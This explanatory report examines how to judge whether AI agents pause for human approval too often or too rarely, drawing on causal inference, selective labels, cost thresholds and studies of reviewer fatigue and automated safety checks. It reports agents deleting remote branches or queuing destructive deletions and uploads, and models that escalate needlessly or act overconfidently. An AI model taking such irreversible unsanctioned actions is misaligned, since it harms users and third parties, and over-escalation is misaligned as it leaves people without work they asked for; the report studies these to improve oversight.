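# How to tell whether an AI agent pauses for human approval too often or too rarely

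## Escalation and the outcome that a pause hides

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own, such as editing files, running commands, issuing refunds or sending messages. Many agents can escalate, which means stopping before an action to ask a person whether to go ahead. The action that waits for the answer is called a paused action. An agent that rarely escalates will sooner or later do damage that a person would have prevented, while one that escalates all the time leaves people with the work it was supposed to take over. It is hard to tell which way an agent errs by counting the pauses that prevented harm, because for many pauses nobody can directly determine whether they did.

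Programmers who share a code base keep separate lines of work, called branches, on their own machines (local branches) and on a server the whole team uses (remote branches). A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the remote branches, picks out those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as an example of what an automatic safety check should stop, adapted from the AI company's log of incidents with its own agents. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

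Suppose the agent pauses before the deletion and the user refuses. The branches may have been left over from finished work, in which case deleting them was what the user wanted and the pause only caused delay. Or one branch may have held the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work, in which case the pause saved a week of labor. In both cases the log contains a request, a proposed command, a pause and a refusal. The deletion would have shown which case was real, but it never took place. The refusal helps little, since a careful user who is unsure what the branches contain would refuse in either case.

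Inspecting the branches may show that one history is far more likely than the other, but this is still a judgment about an event that did not happen. It depends on what the inspector can find out afterwards, such as whether a copy existed on somebody's laptop that day.

Anthropic's incident log also contains a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. Anthropic could record the damage because the command ran. A safety check that works keeps such entries out of future logs, which also removes the evidence that the check was needed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists three incidents that the check "prevented" inside the company. In one, the agent had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and that harm is easy to believe. In another, the agent was about to publish an internal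 report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The damage would have depended on who found the report, which can't be known.

### Two possible results, one of them visible

Statisticians describe this situation in terms of potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, traces the idea's use in studying causes to a 1974 paper by Donald Rubin. Each unit of study (a patient, a pupil, a plot of land) has one result it would show under a treatment and another it would show under the alternative. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both results on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course. The school can record her test score at the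 end, but not the score she would have had after a year of the standard course.

Y(run) is the loss if an agent's action runs as proposed, and Y(pause) is the loss if the agent stops and asks. The value of the pause is Y(run) − Y(pause). When the user refuses, we can observe Y(pause), which is some minutes of a person's time and perhaps a detour while the agent looks for another way. This loss is rarely zero and often small. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model checks actions in the user's place, Anthropic describes the loss from a mistaken block as a single retry. Y(run) is a hidden outcome because the refused action never ran.

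When an agent acts without pausing, people can discover any harm that results, but they don't learn whether a reviewer would have caught it. For example, a hurried reviewer might have approved a bad deletion that the agent ran without review.

Holland described two ways around this problem. The first is to assume that things stay the same from one trial to the next. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can reasonably feel sure that it would have stayed dark otherwise, as long as the lamp has not been flickering by itself. The second is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by giving some units the treatment and others the alternative, and choosing carefully which units get which. Both rely on assumptions that usually can't be tested. With the second method, an evaluator (anyone who later judges the agent's pauses) may never find out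 what one refused deletion would have done, but may still learn how often deletions of that kind do damage.

### What becomes of a paused action

Not every pause hides an outcome. In the software that LangChain's *Human in the loop* documents, a widely used toolkit for building agents, a person who receives a proposed action can approve it, edit it or reject it. (A further option, to respond, exists for tools whose whole purpose is to put a question to the user.)

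When a reviewer approves an action, it runs as proposed and its outcome can be observed. The pause takes the reviewer's time but doesn't hide the outcome, as long as the action has the same result after approval as it would have had immediately. That is usually true when the approval comes within seconds. It is less safe to assume when the approval comes the next morning, because colleagues may have added work to a branch overnight.

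When a reviewer edits an action, the evaluator sees the result of the edited version, not of the agent's original proposal. If the reviewer narrows the deletion to local branches and all goes well, this is no evidence that deleting the remote ones would have gone well too. The edit can also disrupt the agent's next steps. LangChain warns that large changes may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. The results that follow, good or bad, therefore come from the edited action and whatever the agent did next.

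An action never runs if the person refuses it, closes the window or forgets the request. In LangChain's software, an abandoned request stays pending. Users sometimes do the job by hand later, which produces an outcome, but probably in a place where nobody connects it with the pause.

The number of hidden outcomes therefore depends a good deal on the product's design. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several designs. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, as Anthropic reported in August 2026, so nearly all the outcomes become known. A stricter mode for unattended scripts denies almost every action that would otherwise have led to a prompt, so the outcomes of those actions stay hidden. Auto mode, now the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions, lies in between.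 When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route and sometimes asks the user for permission. A block that no person sees hides the outcome just as a refusal does, though it is not strictly an escalation.

### Predictions and actions

Much of the research on when a machine should hand over to a person concerns predictions, where handing over need not hide whether the machine was right. If a model flags possible pneumonia on an X-ray and passes the case to a doctor, its opinion can be recorded alongside the doctor's, and a later test can show who was right.

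In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) studied models that defer some cases to a human expert. They treated the correctness of the model's answer and the correctness of the expert's answer as the two potential outcomes. Both are observable if the model can also be run on the deferred cases at no cost and without side effects. Each deferred case then scores +1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. The average score is the effect of deferring on accuracy for those cases. On hate-speech posts, deferring the 10% of cases that the system ranked as most in need of a person raised accuracy on those cases by about 30 percentage points. On photographs of galaxies, the effect was negative whenever the system deferred more than 30% of cases, which is direct evidence that it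 deferred too often.

The same framework covers situations where using the model on deferred cases is expensive, has side effects or discloses sensitive data. Only the expert's answer is then available for those cases, so Palomba and colleagues could estimate the effect of deferring only for cases close to the cut-off between deferring and not deferring. An agent's actions are an extreme example because the side effect is what needs approval, and a deletion, for instance, has no result to compare until it is carried out.

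For this reason, tests of escalation in language models are often limited to prediction tasks. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight models tasks drawn from records of past human decisions. In one task, based on 119,390 hotel bookings, the model predicted whether the guest would cancel, then either acted on its prediction or escalated. The records showed whether the guest had cancelled even when the model escalated, so the researchers could compare each model's real accuracy with the accuracy implied by its escalations. The implied accuracy was higher than the real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also differed widely in caution. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano did so when its accuracy was about 91 percent.

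These measurements of a model's habits are useful, but they do not carry over to actions whose results exist only if the agent takes them. In one task, the model had to predict whether a lender had approved each loan application, which is on record for every applicant. If the task had instead been to predict whether each applicant would repay, there would have been no answers for the half who were rejected.

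### Selective labels

That missing half is an example of the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term for data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, are recorded. Its main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant first. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a risk score that does well on them may do badly on those whom judges kept in jail. The paper also introduced contraction, a method that uses differences between decision-makers to compare algorithms with judges.

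*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that lending and hiring have the same structure, because a bank cannot see whether an applicant it denied would have repaid the loan, and a firm cannot see how a candidate it rejected would have performed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a further complication in hospitals, where whether an outcome becomes visible can depend on the prognosis that a model is meant to support, and on things that staff notice at the bedside but never write down.

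An agent's log can show which completed actions a stricter agent should have stopped, because their harm is on record, but it cannot directly show which refused actions a more relaxed agent could safely have allowed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem from working as a graduate student for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the algorithm was stricter than the loan officers, its decisions were easy to check because the officers had made the loans and the repayment data existed. Where the algorithm would have lent but the officers had refused, there was no repayment data to check. People who complain that an agent pauses too rarely can therefore point to actual damage, while those who complain that it pauses too often have to rely on inference.

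With agents, unlike in the courtroom, two selections can also happen in a row. The agent first decides which actions to pause, and the reviewer then decides which of those to refuse. An evaluator can often reconstruct the agent's decision, because software can store everything that went into it. The reviewer's decision is harder to reconstruct, because people take into account what D'Amour calls "intangibles" and don't record them. For example, a user might refuse a deletion because a colleague mentioned over lunch that she was still using the branch, and never record that reason.

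### A worked example

A hypothetical agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, runs 9,000 without asking, and pauses 1,000 for human approval. A review costs $5 and a harmful action costs $500, so whether a review is worth paying for depends on how likely the action is to do harm. Of the 9,000 actions that ran, 45 did harm, and all of it was detected. Of the 1,000 paused actions, 40 would have done harm if they had run, but the evaluator does not know this figure.

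In version A of the example, a reviewer answers every pause, approving 970 actions and refusing 30. This 97 percent approval rate matches the one Anthropic reported for its users. In version B, a pause ends the action, as in the mode for unattended scripts.

| Actions | Number | Harmful if run | Harm visible to the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without a pause | 9,000 | 45 | Yes |
| Version A: paused, approved and run | 970 | 35 | Yes |
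| Version A: paused and refused | 30 | 5 | No |
| Version B: paused and ended | 1,000 | 40 | No |

This agent tends to pause the riskier actions, so an evaluator in version B who relies on the rate of harm among the actions that ran will underestimate how many paused actions would have done harm. Of the 9,000 actions that ran, 45 did harm, or 0.5 percent. Applying that rate to the 1,000 paused actions gives an estimate of about 5 harmful actions, but the true number is eight times as high.

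In version A, 970 of the 1,000 outcomes are on record, so the evaluator has far less to guess but can still make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Of the approved actions, 3.6 percent did harm. Applying that rate to the 30 refused actions predicts about one harmful action, but there were five, because the reviewer also picked out the worse cases. Still, the uncertainty in version A is limited to those 30 actions, whereas the log in version B would be identical whether none or all of the 1,000 paused actions would have done harm.

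## What "too often" and "too rarely" mean

Even if the evaluator knew that 40 of the 1,000 paused actions would have done harm, they couldn't tell from that alone whether the agent pauses too often. They would also need to know how much damage the 40 actions would have done, how much time and money the reviews took, and how many of the 40 the reviewer would have refused.

### The break-even risk

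A reviewer spends time on every paused action, harmful or not. The pause prevents harm only if the action is harmful and the reviewer refuses it. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses when asked. On average, then, a pause is worth its cost when

probability of harm × cost of harm × catch rate > cost of review.

Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even risk, the probability of harm at which pausing and running cost the same on average:

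break-even risk = cost of review ÷ (cost of harm × catch rate).

In the example, a review costs $5 and a harmful action costs $500, so the break-even risk is 5 ÷ 500, or 1 percent, if the reviewer refuses every harmful action. The reviewer in version A refused only 5 of the 40 harmful actions, a catch rate of 12.5 percent, which raises the break-even risk to 8 percent.

The 1,000 reviews cost $5,000 either way. A perfect reviewer would prevent all 40 harms, saving $20,000, for a net gain of $15,000. The reviewer in version A prevents five, saving $2,500, for a net loss of $2,500. The agent paused for the same actions in both cases, so a team that loses money on its agent's pauses may have a problem with its reviews, which pausing less often would hide rather than solve.

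These sums leave out wrong refusals. In version A, 25 of the 30 refused actions were harmless, and if each of those refusals cost $20 in lost work, the pauses would lose another $500. Wrong refusals matter far more in version B, where a pause ends the action. There are no $5 reviews, but the pauses stop 960 harmless actions along with the 40 harmful ones. The pauses lose money overall if stopping a harmless action costs more than about $21 on average.

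The catch rate also depends on how much effort goes into a review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up lines of a company's financial statement to check a draft. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so a full check saves time overall if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600). A single lookup saves time from about 1.6 percent (3 ÷ (0.32 × 600)). A quick review that misses most errors can therefore be worthwhile even when errors are too rare to justify a thorough one.

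Much of the theory assumes a good reviewer. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is an early model of a robot that can let a human switch it off. The robot has an incentive to allow this because the model assumes that the robot is uncertain what the human wants and that the human is somewhat rational. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers never err, and leaves their errors to later work.

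*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) suggests how much that assumption can matter. It simulated payments in SNAP, the US food assistance program, and varied how often reviewers correct the real errors that an AI system flags. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if reviewers corrected 60 percent of those errors, and 21 did if they corrected all of them. Raising the AI system's own detection rate from 60 to 100 percent also increased the number from 17 to 21. In this simulation, at least, reviewers missing flagged errors was as harmful as the system failing to flag them.

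*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a similar rule for a weaker model that can hand its task to a stronger one. After finishing its work, the weaker model should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the loss from handing over and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If γ/L is 1 percent and the stronger model is right 95 percent of the time, the weaker one should hand over when its risk of error exceeds 6 percent. This rule adds the stronger model's error rate to the threshold, whereas the rule for human approval divides the threshold by the reviewer's catch rate. They differ because the stronger model starts afresh and may fail where the weaker one would have succeeded, while a reviewer who approves a bad deletion only leaves things as they would have been without the pause.

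### Average and marginal pauses

The 1,000 paused actions have an average risk of 4 percent, and the 9,000 actions that ran have an average risk of 0.5 percent. The break-even risk for a perfect reviewer is 1 percent, so the agent seems to divide its actions sensibly on average. But a few very risky actions can raise the average for paused actions even if many of the pauses are not worth making. To find out whether the agent should pause less, an evaluator has to look at the marginal pauses, meaning the least risky actions that the agent still pauses.

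The table splits the example's actions into bands of equal risk. The last two columns show the gain or loss from reviewing every action in a band for a month, again ignoring wrong refusals.

| What the agent did | Number | Risk of harm | Harmful if run | Value of pausing, perfect reviewer | Value of pausing, 12.5% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 200 | 14% | 28 | +$13,000 | +$750 |
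| Paused | 300 | 3% | 9 | +$3,000 | −$938 |
| Paused | 500 | 0.6% | 3 | −$1,000 | −$2,313 |
| Ran | 200 | 11.5% | 23 | +$10,500 | +$438 |
| Ran | 8,800 | 0.25% | 22 | −$33,000 | −$42,625 |

With a perfect reviewer, the 500 pauses at 0.6 percent are excess pauses, because the harm each could be expected to prevent was too small to justify pausing. The 200 actions that ran at 11.5 percent are missed pauses, because pausing them would have been justified. So this agent pauses both too often and too rarely in the same month. With the weaker reviewer, the 300 pauses at 3 percent are also excess pauses, and the 200 missed pauses are still missed pauses.

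"Too often" and "too rarely" refer to the risk before an action, not to what happened afterwards. Three of the 500 excess pauses would have prevented real damage, and 172 of the 200 pauses at 14 percent risk held up harmless actions. A user who remembers only those harmless cases will blame the agent for many pauses that were worth making.

An escalation rate cannot show any of this. The agent pauses 10 percent of its actions, while the best policy with a perfect reviewer would pause 7 percent, or 700 actions. The agent's 500 excess pauses cost $1,000 a month and its missed pauses cost $10,500, but someone who knew only the two rates would conclude that it should pause less. An agent that paused 700 actions at random would have the right rate, but its pauses would lose about $525 a month.

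Scores that count both kinds of error work better, but they also need to account for how serious each error is. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need and checks whether they ask for it. Its score combines precision (the share of questions that were needed) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent asked about). An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps scores only 14.5 percent, so agents can't score well by asking about everything.

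In the worked example, the same formula gives 0.21 for pausing only the 400 riskiest actions and 0.15 for pausing the best 700. Pausing 700 is worth $3,000 more with a perfect reviewer, but pausing 400 is better with the weaker one. The score ranks the two policies the same way in both cases because the formula leaves out the costs and the reviewer's catch rate.

### A wrong threshold and a wrong ranking

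An agent that escalates according to risk ranks its actions by risk and pauses on those above a threshold. Either the ranking or the threshold can be wrong. Suppose the example's agent ranks its three paused bands correctly but gives all 9,000 other actions the same low score. Raising its threshold would remove the 500 excess pauses. Lowering it enough to pause the 200 actions it missed would mean pausing all 9,000, which would cost $45,000 and prevent $22,500 of harm. The agent can't save the $10,500 until it learns to tell those 200 actions from the rest.

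Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates an agent's ability to tell when it should pause from its threshold for pausing. It uses the hit rate (how often the agent pauses when it should) and the false-alarm rate (how often it pauses when it shouldn't). A function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The agent's ability to tell the cases apart is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Its threshold, or criterion, is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where a higher value means that it needs more evidence before it pauses.

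*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 17 models, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the best result, each handling both tasks correctly in about 59 percent of pairs. But Gemini completed 90.5 percent of the tasks it should have carried out and held back on 65.4 percent of the others, while Claude completed 76.5 percent and held back on 79.0 percent. The criterion was 0.56 for Gemini and 0.01 for Claude. Their d′ values, 2.06 and 1.73, were closer than their behavior suggests, and the margins of error overlapped. GPT-4o, with a d′ of 0.99, was much worse at telling the tasks apart, and changing its threshold would not fix that.

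Thresholds are also easier to move than rankings. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a simple physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry or dangerously wet room. They used a fixed rule to score how much closer each tool would bring the room to normal, which let them measure how much evidence each model needed to say yes. They then shifted some models' thresholds by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity. On a separate tool-use benchmark, this made one Mistral model call a tool in 55 percent of cases, up from 37 percent, but its accuracy fell by about three points.

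Four models trained to reproduce such a shift gained one to five points of accuracy on new questions of the humidifier kind. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points because it made the models better at telling the cases apart, but the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks. A developer whose agent ranks cases poorly can therefore change how often it pauses quite easily and still have an agent that pauses at the wrong moments.

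The right threshold also depends on the stakes. If the reviewer catches every mistake, a $5 review is worthwhile when a deletion has at least a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $5,000 loss. For a $50 loss, the chance must be at least 10 percent. Liu and colleagues found little sign that models make this adjustment. The models refused or asked in 63 percent of cases where the task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62 percent of cases where it only called for a report.

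### Measured thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju expressed the threshold in terms of an agent's confidence. Let p be the probability that the agent's answer is right. Escalating costs c_l, the cost of the person's labor. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, where c_w is the cost of a wrong answer. Escalating is therefore cheaper when p is below 1 − c_l/c_w. They proved that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other, provided the agent estimates p correctly. With the costs in the worked example, the threshold is 99 percent confidence, or a 1 percent break-even risk.

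They also proved that a constant error in the agent's estimates moves the threshold by the same amount, and that larger errors lead to worse decisions. If the threshold is 99 percent, an agent that overrates its accuracy by five percentage points would act whenever its true chance of being right was above 94 percent, and so accept up to a 6 percent chance of being wrong.

To find the thresholds that models actually use, the researchers ran each test as a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model read a case with a hint about how predictable such cases are (for instance, that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with credit scores above 700) and made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half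 the time. These implicit thresholds ranged from about 53 percent to over 100 percent. A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even when its prediction was certain to be right.

None of these thresholds can be judged right or wrong without knowing how bad a wrong answer is compared with an escalation, and the basic prompts didn't include that information. A threshold of 53 percent suits a task where a wrong answer is about twice as bad as an escalation, and 91 percent suits one where it is about 11 times as bad. In the worked example, it is 100 times as bad. The spread in thresholds shows that models behave as if very different ratios applied when the prompt gives none. Model size is a poor guide to the threshold, as two Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters differed by 25 percentage points.

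The models were often overconfident, which is a separate fault from a bad threshold. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97 percent on average, yet it was among the models that escalated most. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 percent was close to its real accuracy of 78 percent, but only because its errors canceled out. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loan applications and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A different threshold can offset a constant error, but no single threshold can offset errors that change direction from one kind of task to another, because they put the cases in the wrong order.

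The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75 percent confidence the right threshold for acting. With this ratio alone, Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices between acting and escalating barely changed, from 62.0 to 63.9 percent. Longer reasoning alone did not help either, but the two together raised its share to 78.8 percent. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7 to 75.8 percent with the ratio alone and to 87.1 percent with longer reasoning as well.

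Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly 98 to 100 percent of the time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data. When they removed the hint, the figure fell to about 84 percent overall, and to between 48 and 68 percent where a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but on accuracy figures it had made up. It had learned to apply a threshold to a known risk. An agent about to delete a set of branches gets no such hint and has to estimate the risk itself, which is the harder part of the job.

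### When the human is wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count only labor as the cost of escalating, which assumes that the human always decides correctly, a catch rate of 100 percent. With a lower catch rate, the confidence threshold becomes 1 − c_l/(c_w × catch rate), where c_l is the labor cost of an escalation and c_w is the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, a reviewer who catches half the errors lowers the threshold from 75 to 50 percent, and one who catches a quarter or less lowers it to zero, so escalating is never worthwhile. A model that escalates only below 53 percent confidence therefore escalates far too rarely if the reviewer is perfect, but about as often as it should if the reviewer catches half the errors.

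Their data cannot test the assumption, because they take the recorded human choice as the correct answer, so a human who receives the case cannot be wrong. This matters little when the record is a plain fact, such as whether a guest cancels a booking, or when the person choosing is the best authority, as a viewer is on which of two films she prefers. It matters more for a lender's decision. If a lender turned down a reliable borrower, a model that would have approved the loan counts as wrong, and escalating the case to the same lender would repeat the mistake and take up the lender's time.

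A user can approve an agent's action by mistake. She has authority over her own files, so if she says she wants the old branches gone, that settles what she wants. But she may be wrong about what the branches contain, and approve a deletion she regrets the next day. A test that treats her approval as proof that the deletion was right would count the pause before it as needless.

### Whose costs count

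So far the cost of harm has been a single figure, but it may fall on more than one person. Suppose a bad deletion costs the user $100 and a colleague $400, and the reviewer is perfect. If the user counts only her own loss, her break-even risk is 5 percent, and the example's 300 pauses at 3 percent risk seem wasteful to her. If she also counts her colleague's loss, the break-even risk falls to 1 percent and the same pauses are worthwhile. She and her colleague could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the agent pauses too often.

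The operator (the company that builds a product on the agent) may err in either direction. If customers do the reviewing in their own time and the operator pays for the damage, a pause costs the operator nothing, so even tiny risks seem to justify one. If the operator pays the reviewers and outsiders suffer the damage, it will want very few pauses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the second situation. Each company in the model bears only a fraction of the harm from its unchecked AI work, so it checks less than would be best for society, and its checking approaches zero as that fraction does. In this report's terms, a company that bears a fifth of the harm has a break-even risk five times too high. The paper's remedies, such as strict liability and compulsory insurance, work by raising the fraction of the harm that the company bears.

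*Delegation Rights* (2026) compares user control of agents with control by the platforms on which the agents operate. In its model, user control encourages users and agent developers to invest more, but generally gives them too little incentive to reduce risks to third parties unless liability rules, certification or payments strengthen that incentive.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models draws a related distinction between operators and users, whose instructions Claude should follow, and third parties, whose interests it should take into account but who have no say in what it does. The constitution lists as faults both checking in more than necessary on simple tasks and taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. It gives no formula for weighing one against the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests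 a coarser rule, under which people approve individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect a vulnerable group.

An evaluator judging an agent on everyone's behalf has to include the losses of people who never see the approval prompt and may never have agreed to the risk. In the worked example, the $500 includes everyone's losses, and the $5 is the cost of the reviewer's time, no matter who pays for it.

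## Why approval rates do not settle the question

Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests by Anthropic's August 2026 count, up from 93 percent in its March report. These figures would show that nearly every pause was needless only if approved actions did not need a pause, which assumes that people approve only harmless actions.

That assumption fails in version A of the worked example, where 35 of the 970 approved actions did harm. Users approve harmful actions in practice too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, users had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

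The approval rate also depends on what the prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's proposals, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 73 percent of the proposals. Others saw a prompt that quoted the restriction and stated the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, and they approved 55 percent. Both groups reviewed the same mix of safe and unsafe proposals, so the difference in approval rates came from the prompt and not from the agent's behavior.

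### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, but only 3 percent of single permission requests. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The gap between the rates also suggests reflexive approval, but the rates would differ even if users read every prompt carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better version.

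Many developers say they don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

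Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 percent. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely, not less, to approve actions this way (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who did not).

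These reports describe habits, and carelessly approving a harmless command does no damage. Measuring how many harmful actions reviewers miss requires a set of actions already known to be harmful.

### The planted-command study

Real examples are scarce (Anthropic had collected 52 for its March report), so one solution is to create artificial ones. For a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

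Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused six that the check allowed, so adding a tester after the check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 and left 110 uncaught.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation and fits what developers say about themselves. But people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the late group, which could account for some of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear.

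An evaluator who plants a deliberately dangerous command can score a refusal as correct without running the command to see what would happen. With over a thousand testers, chance alone would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Airport security has long used the same idea. Many countries require a system that projects fictitious guns or explosives into X-ray images of bags, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Screeners learn at once when they have found a planted image, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain. In the researchers' experiments, people searched for a rare letter among similar shapes, and planted letters made them better at finding the real ones. When there were two target letters, the benefit for each depended on how often that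 letter had been planted. A company that regularly plants dangerous deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting deletions without helping them spot bad refunds, and its measured catch rate would apply only to deletions.

The commands in Anthropic's study were also easier to recognize as dangerous than many real ones, such as the deletion of old branches, so the true catch rate could be below 13.6 percent. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer who recognizes a colleague's branch in a list of branches to delete has the knowledge and the motive to refuse. The study can't show which difference matters more. Still, 1,053 people working on a coding task let most of the plainly dangerous commands through, so we can't assume that approved actions are safe.

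The study doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can infer the number of harmful actions from the refusal rate in real use.

### From a refusal rate to a harmful share

Refusals come from two sources. Reviewers refuse some of the harmful actions, at the catch rate, and some of the harmless ones, at what can be called the wrong-refusal rate. So

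refusal rate = catch rate × harmful share + wrong-refusal rate × (1 − harmful share),

where the harmful share is the fraction of paused actions that would do harm. Solving for it gives

harmful share = (refusal rate − wrong-refusal rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-refusal rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in a few lines, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. The correction also applies to people who answer approval prompts, because they are imperfect graders too.

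The table applies it to the 3 percent of requests that Claude Code users refuse. One column uses the study's overall catch rate, and the other uses the rate late in a session.

| Wrong-refusal rate | Harmful share if the catch rate is 13.6% | Harmful share if the catch rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1% | 60% |
| 1% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 2% | 8.6% | 33% |
| 2.5% | 4.5% | 20% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |

If users catch 13.6 percent of harmful actions, a refusal rate of 3 percent is consistent with any share of harmful actions from zero to about 22 percent. The share is about 22 percent if users never refuse a harmless action, since the refusals are then only the small fraction of harmful actions that users caught. It could be zero if users refuse 3 percent of harmless actions, because those refusals would account for the whole rate.

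The top of the range is not believable. It would mean that about 19 percent of all requests led to harm after a user approved them, and people would notice if that many commands damaged their work. But the approval rate alone can't rule the figure out. This objection relies on what happened after the approvals, which is separate and better evidence.

The lower part of the range still leaves the main question open. At the worked example's prices, 100 reviews cost $500, the same as one harmful action. Users refuse three requests in 100, so the reviews pay for themselves if at least one refusal in three stops a harmful action, again ignoring the work lost to wrong refusals. With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the harmful share must be above the break-even risk of about 7.4 percent. On average, the pauses are worth their cost if users refuse one harmless action in 50, but lose money if users refuse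 one in 40. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to know which refusals were right, but the outcomes of refused actions stay hidden.

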